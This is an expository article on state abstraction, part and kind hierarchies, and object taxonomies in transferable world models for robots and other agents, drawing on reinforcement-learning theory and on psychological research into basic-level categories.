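# State abstraction, part hierarchies and taxonomies of objects in transferable world models

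## Background: world models, parts and kinds

A world model is a learned model that an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to predict the effects of its actions. Its designers must decide what the model's description of the world should contain. A robot that clears a table needs to know where a mug is and whether there is still coffee in it, but it doesn't need to know the pattern on the glaze. State abstraction means leaving out such detail. The objects that remain in the description can be organized by their parts, in a partonomy, and by their kinds, in a taxonomy. Researchers hope that all three will help agents transfer what they have learned to new situations. For example, an agent that encounters a mug of unfamiliar shape may already have plenty of experience with handles and drinking vessels.

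### States, actions and planning

Most work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. The state describes the environment at one moment in enough detail to predict what each action will do. An action is a command the agent can issue, such as "close the gripper". The transition model p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures progress on the task, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. "Markov" means that, given the current state, the earlier history does not improve the prediction of the next state.

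For the table-clearing robot, the state might hold the positions of the gripper and of each object, and whether the gripper is closed. The transition model would then specify that a mug moves with the gripper once the gripper has closed around its handle. *Analogy making as amortised model construction*, a 2025 paper on how agents build such models, notes that an outside designer usually chooses the state variables by hand. Its example is a vacuum-cleaning robot whose description covers obstacles, the concentration of dirt and the return to the charging dock, but not how cosy the living room is.

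Real agents rarely have direct access to the state. They receive observations, typically camera images, which may not reveal all of it. A teapot with its lid on, for example, looks the same full or empty. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the state from its past observations and actions. Accordingly, many learned world models have two components, an encoder and a predictor. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) also uses this division. The encoder turns the observation into a vector (a list of numbers), and the predictor uses that vector and an action to estimate the vector for the next moment.

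In the sense relevant to choosing actions, a world model is a learned transition model, together with its state representation, that an agent uses to plan or to train its behaviour. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) places this kind of model at the core of the concept and evaluates world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible. Zhu notes that people also use the term more loosely, for video generators and many kinds of learned simulators.

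To plan with such a model, the agent searches through predicted futures. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal. A planning program proposes a sequence of actions, runs the predictor once for each action, and measures the distance between the last predicted vector and the goal vector. It then adjusts the sequence to shorten that distance. The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, then takes a new image and plans again, which keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The other common use of a world model is to train a policy, a rule that maps observations directly to actions. The agent learns the policy from imaginary episodes generated with the model, so it needs no search when it acts.

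A model can predict accurately without being useful for either purpose. Zhu gives the extreme example of an encoder that outputs the same constant vector for every observation. Its predictor is always right, but a planner cannot use it because a mug on the table and a mug on the floor have the same representation. A good state representation must drop detail while keeping everything relevant to choosing an action. The theory of state abstraction defines this condition formally.

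### Parts, kinds and uses

Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, brought state abstraction, part hierarchies and taxonomies together for researchers who build learning agents. They describe state abstraction as encoding certain parts of the environment while leaving out irrelevant details, and say that state abstractions can form hierarchies, by part or by kind. Their example is a beer mug, a wine glass and a teapot, which fall into different groups depending on what one asks about them.

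| Object | Kind | Main parts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | drinking vessel | body, handle | graspable container |
| Wine glass | drinking vessel | bowl, stem, foot | graspable container |
| Teapot | pot | body, handle, spout, lid | graspable container |

A mug belongs with a wine glass by kind and with a teapot by part, since the mug and teapot both have handles. Grouping by use does not distinguish the three objects.

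Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, distinguish the two hierarchies with a simple verbal test. Kinds fit the sentence frame "is a" (a mug is a drinking vessel), and parts fit "has a" (a mug has a handle). Both relations run in one direction only, and both are transitive: a part of a part is a part of the whole, and a kind of a kind belongs to the wider kind. This may be why people have often confused them. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* criticizes psychological experiments on class inclusion for frequently counting part-whole pairs among their examples.

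The difference between kinds and parts matters a lot for prediction, because subkinds inherit the properties of their kind, while parts don't inherit the properties of the whole. If drinking vessels hold liquid, then mugs hold liquid, and so does any particular type of mug, but it doesn't follow that a mug's handle does. An agent that has correctly placed a new object in a taxonomy can therefore apply everything it knows about the wider class to that object.

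A partonomy supports a different inference, from a component's appearance to its function. Tversky and Hemenway point out that part names, unlike descriptions such as "red" or "heavy", convey both. A handle is typically long, thin and sized to fit the hand, and it is also the thing one grasps. An agent that finds such a shape in an image can predict what will happen when it closes its gripper there, whatever the rest of the object looks like. Eppe and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that has learned to grasp a glass by its stem could grasp a stem-like part of a teapot the same way. The inference can fail, for example if a handle is ornamental and brittle, and Tversky and Hemenway treat "similar parts will have similar functions" as a working assumption that may be wrong.

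There is also no single correct taxonomy. In Tversky and Hemenway's example, knives are tools, weapons and kitchen utensils. Similarly, a mug is both a drinking vessel and a graspable container. The most useful grouping depends on the action. A mug belongs with a teapot when the agent wants to hook a finger through it, and with a wine glass when the agent wants to drink from the rim. A grouping helps a world model only to the extent that its members respond alike to the agent's actions. Functional roles, such as "container", group objects on this basis, and objects of quite different kinds can fill the same role.

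### Why composition should help

Parts, kinds and roles are useful to an agent only if it can recombine them. A representation is compositional when it consists of smaller representations and there are rules for combining them. The expression grasp(mug) is compositional, unlike a single code number for the event of grasping a mug, because "grasp" and "mug" keep their meaning in grasp(teapot) and push(mug). A vector can also be compositional if it is the result of an operation on two other vectors.

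Treating actions and objects separately could greatly reduce the number of ways to match one task to another. Suppose an agent has mastered a task with four types of action (grasp, push, move, release) and four types of object (glass, cup, teapot, spoon), and wants to find out how the elements of a second task, also with four of each, correspond to those of the first. If each combination of action and object is an unrelated symbol, each task has 16 symbols, and there are 16! ways to match them one to one, about 21 trillion. If the agent matches actions with actions and objects with objects, there are 4! × 4! = 576 ways.

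Composition also reduces the evidence the agent needs. When the agent discovers that grasp(glass) corresponds to some pair in the new task, it learns the counterparts of both "grasp" and "glass". Three such discoveries, each with a different action and a different object, settle the whole matching, because the last action and object follow by elimination. With 16 unrelated symbols, the agent needs fifteen discoveries. Eppe and colleagues use the same four actions and four objects but do not count complete one-to-one matchings. Their formulas give 8 possible mappings without composition and 4 with it, a far smaller difference in the same direction.

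An agent that searches only the 576 matchings, a small subset of the 21 trillion, assumes that the right answer splits neatly into actions and objects. If the answer does not split this way, the agent will miss it. For example, a push that slides a mug across the table may knock over a wine glass, so knowledge of "push" learned on mugs is misleading unless the description of the glass includes whatever makes it tip. Some combinations make no sense, such as "grasping a cloud", an example from Eppe and colleagues. They propose using knowledge of the world to restrict what can fill each slot in an expression, so that only graspable things can be the target of a grasp. Grouping objects by use helps here because it marks in advance which objects an action can apply to.

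Eppe and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiding Jiang and co-workers as evidence that composition helps in practice. Jiang's team described an agent's high-level actions in ordinary language, and the agent transferred better to new tasks with these descriptions than with non-compositional ones. The result concerns only actions, and there was much less evidence about states.

### How little of this agents had learned by 2020

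In hierarchical reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial, error and reward, with an upper layer choosing subgoals or skills and a lower layer turning them into movements. Eppe and colleagues reviewed the field and tabulated more than forty methods. All of them abstract actions, since that is what makes a method hierarchical. Only about a third also abstract states, and most of those use abstraction functions that a programmer wrote by hand.

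Eppe and colleagues use the example of a gripper to explain why the layers need different states. To carry an object, the layer that controls the motors needs the object's precise shape and weight. The planning layer needs a couple of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the object is within reach and whether it is light enough to lift. In 2020, a few hierarchical methods derived their abstractions automatically, for example by clustering states. Researchers had also begun to learn abstract states by training a network to predict what comes next, but Eppe and colleagues knew of nobody who had used such a predictor in a hierarchical method.

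The 2020 text was a preprint. The accepted version, *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022), keeps the complaint that programmers still define many abstraction functions by hand, but drops partonomy and taxonomy from its main text. It describes state abstraction through properties of objects such as graspability, containment and hollowness. The change is substantive, because a property like hollowness can belong to a mug, a drawer and a cave, and an agent can use it without any tree of parts or kinds. It is an open question whether learned world models need the trees or do as well with a set of useful properties, and the later experiments bear on it.

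Some world models now learn hierarchies of prediction. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a coarse predictor's long-range predictions as subgoals for planning with a fine predictor. Both predictors work on the same vectors, so they differ in how far ahead they predict but not in how they describe the world. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own vectors. Each level encodes the output of the level below and predicts twice as far ahead in a single step. Nobody specifies what the upper levels should leave out, but training penalises bad predictions, so they tend to lose whatever they cannot predict at their range.

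Zhang and colleagues checked this by training small networks to recover quantities from the vectors at each level. In a maze crossed by a simulated four-legged "ant", the ant's position was easy to recover at every level, but its posture, which changes many times faster, was harder to recover at higher levels. The ant reached its goal in 73% of trials when planning used three levels, compared with 18% when it used one. A version that divided time in the same way but used only one set of vectors scored little more than half as high as the three-level version, so losing detail itself helped in the maze. The two versions did about equally well at navigating four rooms and pushing a T-shaped block.

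Results on object manipulation are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found little selective loss of detail, which they attribute to the data: their method separates fast-changing quantities from slow ones, and in manipulation the two change at speeds that are too similar. The method also has no way to remove the pattern on a mug's glaze, because a pattern that never changes is perfectly predictable. A hierarchy of timescales therefore cannot replace a hierarchy of parts or kinds.

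### Four kinds of novelty

The claim that a model "generalises to new objects" can mean very different things. Suppose an agent has learned from one mug, one wine glass and one teapot. It could then meet something new in four ways.

- A new arrangement of known objects: the mug now stands behind the teapot, or there are three mugs where there was one.
- A new appearance: the mug is red where it used to be white, or the light has changed.
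- A new shape within a known kind: the agent meets a tall mug with a square handle.
- A new kind of object: the agent meets a watering can.

The most demanding test is zero-shot transfer, in which the agent uses its learned model in the new situation without further training. The knowledge it can reuse depends on what is new. If the objects are rearranged, knowledge of each object still holds, provided that the model stores them separately. A new appearance should not harm the predictions of a model whose state leaves appearance out. The agent can predict most of what it needs to know about the tall mug from the class "mug", although the grasp has to fit a different geometry. The watering can belongs to no class the agent knows, so whatever transfers must come through its handle and spout or its role as a container.

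Published tests mostly concern recombination. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features, with the objects and their relations held fixed, from new combinations of objects, such as a stack of three blocks after training on stacks of two. For a model trained on white mugs and red teapots, a red mug is a new combination of features and so a new appearance, while the taller stack is a new arrangement. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests combinations of features by holding back a fifth of all combinations of object properties and training on progressively smaller shares of the rest. Its introduction notes that accuracy still drops on unseen combinations even with larger models and datasets. Neither sort of test contains an unfamiliar shape or kind, so a good score doesn't show what the model would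 do with the watering can. *Relational Structural Causal Models* also describes the performance of object-based world models on new combinations of objects as relatively understudied.

The border between a new shape and a new kind is not sharp. Tversky and Hemenway note that cups are sometimes hard to tell from mugs, and stools from chairs. A handleless cup will count as a new kind in one dataset and as an odd mug in another. Reported success on "unseen categories" therefore depends on how the experimenters defined their categories and on how many parts the unseen objects share with the training objects.

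## Which details of a state can be dropped

An agent that leaves colour out of its state treats a red mug and a white one the same way. Whether this causes problems depends on the task, and the theory of state abstraction gives exact conditions for when a detail can be dropped safely.

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, uses chess to argue that a general-purpose agent cannot avoid choosing which details to drop. The chess program AlphaZero receives the board as an 8 × 8 array, where each square is empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours. Its human designers chose that description. A general-purpose robot with a camera starts from high-resolution images and motor commands, because it may also have to juggle or drive a car. It can feasibly learn chess only if it builds something like AlphaZero's array for itself, and the array must be the same whatever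 the camera angle, the lighting, the size of the pieces or the number of joints in the robot's arm. The array is useless for juggling, so the robot needs a different abstraction for each problem. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who does not need to think about where the car is.

### From states to abstract states

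A state abstraction is a function φ from the set of states to a set of abstract states, normally a smaller one. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the agent treats s₁ and s₂ as the same state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide hallway, N cells across and M cells long, with the exit at the far end. An agent whose only goal is to reach the exit can drop its sideways position, which reduces N × M states to M.

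To plan with abstract states, the agent needs rewards and a transition model for them, and Abel constructs both by averaging. Each detailed state s gets a weight w(s), and the weights within one abstract state add up to 1. The reward of an abstract state x is the weighted average of its members' rewards. The chance of moving from x to another abstract state y is

p(y | x, a) = Σ w(s) p(s′ | s, a), summed over all s in x and all s′ in y.

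The result is a smaller Markov decision process. The agent solves it, then acts in the real environment by looking up φ(s) and taking the action that the solution prescribes for that abstract state. If the states in each group behave alike, averaging introduces no error. Otherwise the abstract model is wrong for some of them, though it may still lead to good decisions.

### What merged states must have in common

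How similar the states grouped together must be depends on what the agent wants to preserve, which is usually expressed through values. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V\* and Q\* are the values under the best possible policy.

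Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five ordered types. The table gives the guarantees as Walsh, Li and Littman summarize them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Q-learning needs no transition model. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state.

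| Merged states share | Planning in the abstract model | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q-values, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
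| Best action, and its value | Finds an optimal policy | May fail to converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but its values still yield an optimal policy |
| Best action only | Can settle on a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

Any grouping that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in the rows below. Lower rows therefore allow larger groups and a smaller model, but give weaker guarantees.

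The loosest condition only requires merged states to share a best action. An optimal policy for the real environment can still assign one action to each group, but a planner may fail to find it. Suppose a robot is serving a guest. It can offer a biscuit, which earns 0.7 and ends the task, or it can fetch a full mug or an empty one. With either mug in its gripper, the best action is to hand it over, which earns 1 for the full mug and 0.2 for the empty one. The loosest condition therefore allows the robot to merge "holding a full mug" and "holding an empty mug". With equal weights, the merged state is worth 0.6, so a planner picks the biscuit and collects 0.7 instead of 1. The condition one row up forbids this merger because the two states have different values. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which tries out whole policies instead of estimating values, may still succeed with the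 loosest condition.

One example is a grid world with four state variables: the agent's X and Y position, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or advance the counter, for a fixed penalty. An abstraction that preserves the optimal Q-values for every action drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the Q-value of advancing it, even though an optimal agent never does so. Preserving only the best action and its value lets the agent drop the colour as well. Preserving only the best action leaves just X, and planning then fails. To group states by optimal Q-values, as the intermediate conditions require, an agent must generally have solved the task already. The strictest condition refers only to rewards and transitions, so an agent can check it before solving the task.

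### Bisimulations and homomorphisms

Researchers call an abstraction that satisfies the strictest condition a bisimulation. For any two states with φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), every action a and every group B, it requires

r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a) and Σ p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ p(s′ | s₂, a), with both sums over all s′ in B.

The second equation requires the two states to have the same total chance of landing in each group, but they may lead to different detailed states within a group. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a grid of 30 rows and 3 columns, where every action taken in the right-hand column earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The row affects neither the reward nor the chance of moving to each column, so the 90 cells reduce to three abstract states, one per column.

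Dean and Givan brought bisimulation to Markov decision processes in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, which gives an algorithm for finding the coarsest grouping. The algorithm starts with large groups whose members have equal rewards, and splits a group whenever its members differ in their chance of reaching some other group. When no group needs splitting, the grouping is a bisimulation. Tolerating small differences makes the problem much harder. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

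Bisimulation compares actions by name. If "left" in one room does what "right" does in its mirror image, a bisimulation keeps the two rooms apart. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's framework to such symmetries. An MDP homomorphism consists of a function f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a function gₛ from the actions available there to abstract actions. The abstract model, with reward r′ and transitions p′, must satisfy

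r′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = r(s, a) and p′(y | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ p(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ with f(s′) = y.

A bisimulation is the special case of a homomorphism in which gₛ leaves every action unchanged. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that a homomorphism, unlike a bisimulation, can match different actions in different states if they play the same control role. The agent solves the small problem and translates each abstract action back into one that fits its current state. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), a homomorphism preserves the value of every translated policy, not only the optimal one.

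*Relativized Options*, also by Ravindran and Barto, tested the idea on transfer between rooms. A simulated agent had to collect an object from each of five rooms with similar shapes but different orientations. It learned one policy for a standard room and applied it to each real room through one of eight rotations and reflections, so "east" in the standard room became "west" in one room and "north" in another. To choose the transformation, the agent updated the probability of each as it moved. In a room that needed a quarter turn, it had settled on the right one by the tenth update. It did about as well as an agent that knew all the transformations in advance, while an agent learning from single steps alone did not begin to improve until after 30,000 iterations. Ravindran and Barto supplied the standard room and the eight candidate transformations.

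An abstraction can be safe without being a homomorphism. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a wider class for hierarchical agents and proves that it contains every bisimulation and every homomorphism. It also gives an example, with three states and one action, of an abstraction in the class that matches no homomorphism.

### Three cups on a shelf

Suppose there are three cups, each on the table or on the shelf and each red, blue or green. Each cup has 2 × 3 = 6 possible conditions, so the scene has 6³ = 216 states. The agent has one action per cup, which moves that cup to the other place. It earns a reward of 1 whenever all three cups are on the shelf.

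Colour affects neither the moves nor the reward, so grouping states that differ only in colour gives a bisimulation. This leaves 2³ = 8 states. No coarser bisimulation exists, because for any two of these eight states, some sequence of moves gets all the cups onto the shelf from one but not from the other.

A homomorphism can go further by treating the cups as interchangeable. Let f(s) be the number of cups on the shelf, which leaves four abstract states, 0 to 3, and let the abstract actions be "put one up" and "take one down". The function gₛ translates "move cup 1" into "put one up" if cup 1 is on the table and into "take one down" if it is on the shelf. This relabelling is essential because the same action can have different effects in states with the same count. "Move cup 1" empties the shelf if only cup 1 is there, but leaves two cups on it if only cup 2 is there. When two cups are on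 the table, the agent carries out "put one up" by picking either cup with probability ½.

Three cups can be rearranged in six ways, but treating them as interchangeable only halves the eight states, because swapping two cups that are both on the table changes nothing. Larger symmetries give larger savings. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a symmetry reduces the experience an agent needs. The standard upper bound on the number of episodes in which the agent still performs noticeably below the optimum grows with the number of states, actions and possible next states. If a symmetry halves each of these, the bound falls to an eighth. Mazouz and colleagues also report faster learning on simulated robots. Their analysis assumes that the symmetry is exact, and world models that use object classes make a similar assumption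 about all members of a class. Real cups differ in weight and handle shape, so whether an agent can treat them as interchangeable depends on what it does with them.

If the goal becomes "a red cup on the shelf", the eight-state model still predicts every move correctly, but it groups states with different rewards. When only cup 1 is on the shelf, the agent has succeeded if that cup is red but not if it is blue. Weighting the grouped states equally gives an abstract reward of ⅓, which is wrong for all of them. If all the cups start on the table and exactly one is red, an agent that sees colour needs one move. A colour-blind agent needs two on average and cannot tell when to stop.

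The agent does not need all 216 states for the new goal either. It can merge blue with green and ignore the place of any cup that is not red. Each cup is then "not red", "red on the table" or "red on the shelf", which makes 27 states, or 10 if the cups are interchangeable. Unlike the colour-blind abstraction, though, this one drops the places of the blue and green cups, which the agent would need if its next job were to clear the table.

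### The cost of merging states that are only similar

In practice hardly any two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated what an agent can lose by merging states that are nearly alike. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent merges states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The policy it finds by planning with the abstract states then has a value within

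2ε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible, from every starting state. The bound comes from adding up errors twice. Averaging over a group introduces an error of at most ε at each step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most ε / (1 − γ) in the estimated Q-values. An agent that compares two actions using such estimates can misjudge both, so a single choice costs it at most 2ε / (1 − γ). Adding up the cost of all later choices, again with discounting, contributes the other factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

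With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, a fifth of the maximum. If ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 10 and is uninformative, because no policy could lose more than that. Agents with a higher γ need much finer distinctions. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only for ε below 0.005.

The bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, the approximate version of bisimulation, is far looser: 2ε (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where n is the number of detailed states. For the 216 states of the cup example and γ = 0.9, ε has to be below about 0.000026 for the bound to be informative. This is a worst case, and an agent may do much better, but the bound is little help to a designer whose learned model makes errors of a few per cent.

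Similarity also doesn't define groups uniquely. If A is within ε of B and B is within ε of C, A and C may differ by as much as 2ε. Abel discusses one remedy, which is to round every optimal Q-value up to a multiple of some number d and merge states whose rounded values all agree. This gives the same bound with d in place of ε. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduced a family of abstractions that are transitive in this way, for which an algorithm can efficiently find the best grouping.

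Finer distinctions require more data, because the agent must collect experience for each abstract state separately. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with a large dataset should prefer an abstraction that is faithful to the environment, but that a coarse, lossy one may work better when data is limited.

### Learning an abstraction by prediction

An agent that learns from images cannot check the bisimulation conditions directly, since it has no list of states and does not know the transition model. It can train towards them by adjusting its encoder φ and predictor f to reduce the squared error

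‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

over many recorded steps. If the environment is deterministic and the error reaches zero, two states with the same vector lead to the same next vector for every action. This is the transition half of the definition of bisimulation. Predicting the reward from the vector as well supplies the other half.

Without the reward condition, the agent can satisfy the transition condition trivially by putting all states into a single group, because every action then leads from that group back to itself with probability 1. The matching encoder gives every observation the same vector, as in Zhu's example of a model that is perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers call this representation collapse. An encoder trained only to minimize prediction error can always reach zero error this way, so designers have to add something that keeps the vectors apart, and that addition affects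 which details survive.

The oldest way to prevent collapse is to make the model reconstruct the image from its vector. Zhu mentions the world models PlaNet and Dreamer as examples. A constant vector cannot reproduce different images, so the encoder does not collapse, but reconstruction also pushes it to store everything the camera sees, including the glaze on the mug.

Biza and colleagues instead trained an encoder to predict the Q-values of a conventional agent they had already trained. At the same time, the encoder's vectors were clustered into a fixed number of abstract states, with a table of transition probabilities for each action. Without the Q-values, the model tended to collapse. Their main test was a simulated 4 × 4 grid on which an agent used depth images of 64 × 64 pixels to pick up and place pucks, boxes, squares and plus-shaped objects. Shape and size do not affect picking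 and placing in this world, so a good abstraction should ignore them.

Biza and colleagues scored the groupings by purity, the proportion of images whose true state is the most common one in their group. Purity was 97% for stacking two objects. For stacking three, where the smallest bisimulation has 936 abstract states and the model had 1,000 available, purity was 91%, compared with 67% for a version that clustered the vectors without learning transitions. The abstract model also let the agent plan for goals it had not trained on. After training only on stacking two objects, it placed two objects in a row in 98.6% of attempts, compared with 19.4% for random actions. After training on stacking three, it placed three in a row in only 41%. When building two stacks of two, a task with more abstract states than the model could hold, it succeeded in 46% of attempts even after training on that task.

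These are new goals with familiar objects. All four types of shape were in the training data, and the agent could plan for a goal only if the data contained examples of it. Biza and colleagues note that bisimulation does not exploit symmetry and does not scale to long tasks. In simplified Atari games, where an episode can last hundreds of steps, planning with the abstract model produced a useful policy in only one of four.

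### Reward-free prediction in 2025 and 2026

Many recent world models use a continuous vector instead of a table of groups, and learn it without reward. They differ in how they prevent collapse, where every state gets the same vector. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the prediction towards the correct next vector and pushes it away from the vectors of other states. LeWorldModel, which Zhu describes, adds a penalty that pushes the vectors as a whole towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Identical vectors have no spread, so the penalty rules them out.

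Another approach changes how the error affects the encoder. In *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), the agent has two encoders. One processes the current image. The other, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, processes future images and supplies the targets for predictions up to five steps ahead. Training adjusts the prediction but treats the target as fixed, a technique called stop-gradient. The encoder therefore cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction, though it would still get an error of zero if it produced the same vector for every image. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) studies why training avoids this solution. In its model, a simplified classification problem that can be solved mathematically, stop-gradient allows stable solutions in which the classes stay apart.

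*R2R2* (2026) draws on a result about which features self-prediction keeps. The best representation with k numbers spans the top k right eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every state, and the expected number one step later is a fixed multiple of the present one. The largest possible multiple is 1, for quantities that stay the same. A cup's colour never changes, so a number that codes for colour ranks at the top. Self-prediction thus favours persistent features whether or not they matter, a limitation it shares with the hierarchical model H-JEPA.

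*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a method that predicts both the next vector and the next observation, and compares two reduced versions that each predict only one. The version that predicted vectors tended to have better information about the current positions of the robot's joints. The version that predicted observations generally had better information about their next positions, and so about the effects of actions.

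### One task or many

Which details an agent can ignore depends on the reward. The 27-state abstraction of the cups works for "a red cup on the shelf" but is useless for clearing the table. Walsh and colleagues proposed a cautious compromise in which the agent solves several source tasks and keeps every variable that was relevant to at least one of them. For the cups, combining "all cups on the shelf" with "a red cup on the shelf" keeps each cup's place and whether it is red, which gives 4³ = 64 states. This abstraction still fails if the next task requires a blue cup. The method's guarantees hold when there are many source tasks and they come from the same distribution as the new one. If the source tasks are few or the new task is rare, the agent may lack a variable it needs.

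*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* also gives guarantees for its abstractions over a distribution of tasks. The practical benefit may be small, since *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* reports that state abstractions improved learning over a series of tasks only in the simplest settings. It combines them with abstract actions to get better results.

A model that keeps all the dynamics isn't tied to one reward, but it also has to predict things like a television playing behind the cups. It then uses capacity and training data on a picture that no task will involve. Konidaris's chess robot has the same problem whenever something moves in the background.

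*VPFlow* (2026) trains multi-step predictions to agree with goal-conditioned values, which estimate how good a state is for reaching each of many possible goals. This implicitly prevents collapse, because states at different distances from a goal need different values, and it arranges the state vectors by their number of steps from goals. The model still depends on the choice of training goals. If none of them involves a cup's colour, the values don't train the encoder to keep it.

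### Causal and controllable variables

Another criterion, illustrated by the television, is to keep what causes the outcomes the agent cares about and drop what merely appears alongside them. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, models each observation as the product of a causal part of the state and a spurious part, and presents a method for learning representations that do not vary with the spurious part. Camera angle is a typical spurious detail. In one experiment, a simulated running cheetah appears from two angles in training and from a third in evaluation. Experience from several environments helps because an agent that has only seen one angle has no evidence that the angle is irrelevant. Lyle also shows that spurious variables can harm generalization even when they are uncorrelated with anything that matters, at least for agents that estimate values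 as a weighted sum of state variables.

Abel describes related algorithms for block MDPs, environments in which a small hidden state produces rich images and each image can come from only one hidden state. An algorithm by Misra and co-workers merges observations that are "kinematically inseparable", meaning that every action leads from them to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and that they are equally likely to follow from any earlier observation and action. The algorithm merges images that differ only by random flicker, so the agent can ignore the flicker. It keeps the frames of a television programme separate because each frame depends on the one before, so the programme becomes part of the state even though the agent has no influence on it.

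An agent can exclude the programme by keeping only the variables that its actions affect. One way to do this is to train the encoder so that another network can infer the agent's action from two successive vectors. The programme does not help with that inference, so the encoder can drop it. But an agent may need to know about things it cannot control. The robot cannot change a cup's colour, but it must see the colour to put a red cup on the shelf, and it cannot safely pick up a mug if it ignores a person reaching for the same one.

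## How people use parts, kinds and simplified states

An agent that starts from camera images has to find promising groupings before it can check whether they are safe. People seem to find such groupings without effort. Psychologists have measured which categories people use when they have no particular task, and which objects they keep in mind when they have one. Both measurements are relevant to what a world model should contain.

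### The basic level

The same object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people nearly always call it a chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level the basic level and argued that it reflects how the world is arranged as well as how people talk. Certain attributes tend to occur together. An animal with feathers probably has wings, and a thing that looks like a chair is probably good for sitting on. Narrow categories predict more attributes but require people to make more distinctions. The basic level is a compromise, the broadest level at which members of a category still share many attributes.

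Rosch and colleagues drew up nine taxonomies, each with three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They gave 200 students 90 seconds per name to list the attributes of what it named. An attribute counted only if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. Another 200 students described the body movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted only if at least four students gave it for the same body part at the same point in the sequence, such as bending the knees after turning one's back to a chair.

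| Level | Example | Shared attributes | Shared movements | Attributes that are parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | furniture | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Basic | chair | 9 | 18 | 64% |
| Subordinate | kitchen chair | 10 | 17 | 60% |

The figures are averages for six of the taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles. The last column comes from Tversky and Hemenway's later analysis of the same attribute lists.

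The movements column is the most interesting one for an agent that acts. People who know only that an object is furniture know almost nothing about how to move towards it, but once they know it is a chair they can predict a whole sequence of movements. Learning which kind of chair it is adds nothing measurable. The students had only imagined these movements, so Rosch and colleagues also had people watch someone sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail. For three of the four actions, the observers reported every movement on the imagined list and a few more.

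Shape follows the same pattern. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same size and laid them over one another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines overlapped more with others from their own basic category than with those from neighbouring categories. They also averaged pairs of outlines into merged shapes. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students correctly named that category for an average of 25 of 32 merged shapes. When the outlines came from different categories, such as a chair and a bed, students did no better than chance at recognizing the result as furniture, unless one of the original objects was still identifiable.

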